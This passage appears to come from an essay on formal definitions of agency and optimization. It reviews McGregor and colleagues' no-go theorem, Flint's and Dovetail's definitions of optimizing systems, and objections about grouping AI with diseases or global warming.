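Any deterministic behaviour is the best way to achieve something, so optimal behaviour is not a special mark of agents that an observer could test for. McGregor and colleagues call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, the companion paper that contains the proofs, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) say that their work calls into question whether we can in principle distinguish agents from non-agents in the way that Orseau and colleagues tried to. However, Orseau and colleagues either use a short list of goals or give less weight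 to complicated ones, whereas the theorem treats all goals and beliefs alike. The theorem shows that such restrictions are necessary for making the distinction, but leaves open whether they are enough.

Requiring the interpretation to stay consistent over time doesn't help much either. If a system behaves optimally for one environment, then after each step it still behaves optimally for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that it assumes the system hasn't succeeded yet. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the system has already succeeded and is now in a room where button A brings another success, and a 10% chance that it hasn't and is in a room where only button B works. The system should press B, because one success is enough and its choice matters only if it hasn't had one. Since every optimal system allows this kind of update, the trivial interpretations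 pass the test along with the sensible ones.

The results change if we compare a system only with others that have similar limitations. Consider a driver who must go straight on at the first junction and turn off at the second, but can't tell the two apart or remember passing one. Always turning and never turning both fail. Tossing a coin at each junction works a quarter of the time, which is the best this driver can do. So a random behaviour can be uniquely best among those available to a limited system. For some kinds of limitation, including this one, the consistency result can also fail.

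McGregor and colleagues suspect that limitations like these may help to rank interpretations. Their framework shows which interpretations are consistent with a system's behaviour but lacks a way to rank them, which they call a crucial missing component of their work. They doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by supposing it believes it must do exactly what it does. The interpretations of a single system can also differ greatly in character. In classical decision theory, by contrast, a person's preferences usually determine their utilities up to fairly simple transformations. With von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, for example, only the zero point and the unit are free, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

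The theorem doesn't imply that every system has a target in Flint's sense. The counter that runs from 0 to 999 is deterministic, so there is an environment in which its behaviour is uniquely best, but its convergence score is zero if the counter has to stay in its target. Finding a goal for a system is easier than finding a small target for it, because the analyst can invent the environment in which the system pursues the goal.

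Even all the facts about a system's targets would leave some questions about its goals open. McGregor and colleagues point out that someone can believe a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Both statements are true in exactly the same states, so as targets they are the same set.

### Accepting that almost everything optimizes

*Defining optimization*, from the research group Dovetail, counts any system with an attractor as an optimizer. It explains that this seems wrong to many people because they are interested in optimization as something unusual, surprising or impressive, and a simple attractor is none of these.

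Accepting attractors as targets is much more reasonable than accepting every outcome. A ball in a valley comes to rest at the bottom wherever it starts, whereas a frictionless pendulum keeps swinging as widely as it did at the start. The criterion "has an attractor smaller than its basin" therefore separates the two systems, while "ends up where it ends up" is true of every system. Dovetail also treats these as separate cases.

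The reviewer who thought Flint's perturbation clause was redundant saw a problem with accepting even the first clause. On Flint's definition, bacteria optimize for infection and runaway global warming optimizes for higher temperatures. Some physicists have worried that a particle accelerator might create a bubble of a different kind of vacuum, which would optimize for expanding. If we use the definition to identify a class of risks, it groups pandemics and warming with advanced AI, although each needs a very different solution.

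A broad class can be useful even if its members need different remedies. Exponential growth covers savings accounts, bacteria and nuclear chain reactions, which all follow the same mathematics. The reviewer's objection matters only if someone uses the class to decide what is dangerous, but Flint and Dovetail both do something like this. Flint thinks optimizing systems deserve special attention because they could reshape the world, and Dovetail wants a definition because it thinks the danger of powerful AI comes from its ability to strongly optimize its environment.

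Flint can reply that optimization comes in degrees. The universe counts only as an extremely weak optimizing system, and a ball in a valley is a weaker one than the same ball with a robot tending it. This helps with trivial cases, but a single score doesn't separate AI from a disease. In a simple model, an infection spreads through 1,000 people until everyone has it, and nobody recovers. The basin contains every combination of healthy and infected people with at least one infection, which makes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1, and the target contains only the combination in which everyone is infected. The infection scores almost exactly 1,000 bits, while a robot that puts a vase in the right one of 1,000 places scores about 10 bits.

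Ranking systems by robustness is also unhelpful, because it can place a tree above a robot even though the tree is no more dangerous. Flint notes that a tree cut off at the base can grow a new trunk, while changing a single bit in a robot's critical code may disable it.

Flint's other scales distinguish these cases better. A robot is retargetable because a microscopic change could give it a different target, but no such change would redirect global warming. He also asks how clearly we can separate the part of a system that optimizes from the part it acts on, which is easy for a robot with a vase and much harder for a tree. These differences affect the choice of remedy, because looking for a way to change the goal makes sense for a robot but not for the atmosphere.

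The reviewer would separate agents from other systems by their ability to learn what kind of world they are in. Warming and vacuum bubbles clearly can't do this. Bacteria are a less clear case, since a population can evolve resistance to a drug that none of its ancestors encountered. Focusing on agents also brings back the problem of deciding which systems are agents, and the theorem about the flashing light shows that we can't decide this just by checking whether some goal fits a system's behavior.

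Another commenter on Flint's essay suggests a different restriction, as part of an argument about the risks of AI. The commenter defines a task as an environment together with a target, but considers only "interesting" tasks, such as building a chair, and leaves out tasks like getting the molecules of the air into one particular arrangement. A program then counts as an optimizing AI if adding it to the environment of some interesting task creates a system that converges on the target. (The commenter admits that this includes accounting programs, which form an optimizing system for correct accounts when a person uses them.)

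The commenter then measures the generality of a system's intelligence by the number and diversity of the tasks it can solve. This measure would fail without the restriction. If every set of states counted as a task, the halving system would solve 32,768 of the 65,536 possible tasks, because that many sets contain 0. Any other system that always settled in one particular state of the sixteen, such as 7, would solve exactly as many.

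What counts as "interesting" depends on the observer, but that matters little here. People who worry about what a system might do already care about some outcomes, such as whether anyone survives, and can ask whether the system converges on states in which nobody does. They chose that target because it matters to them, but the answer still depends on the system.
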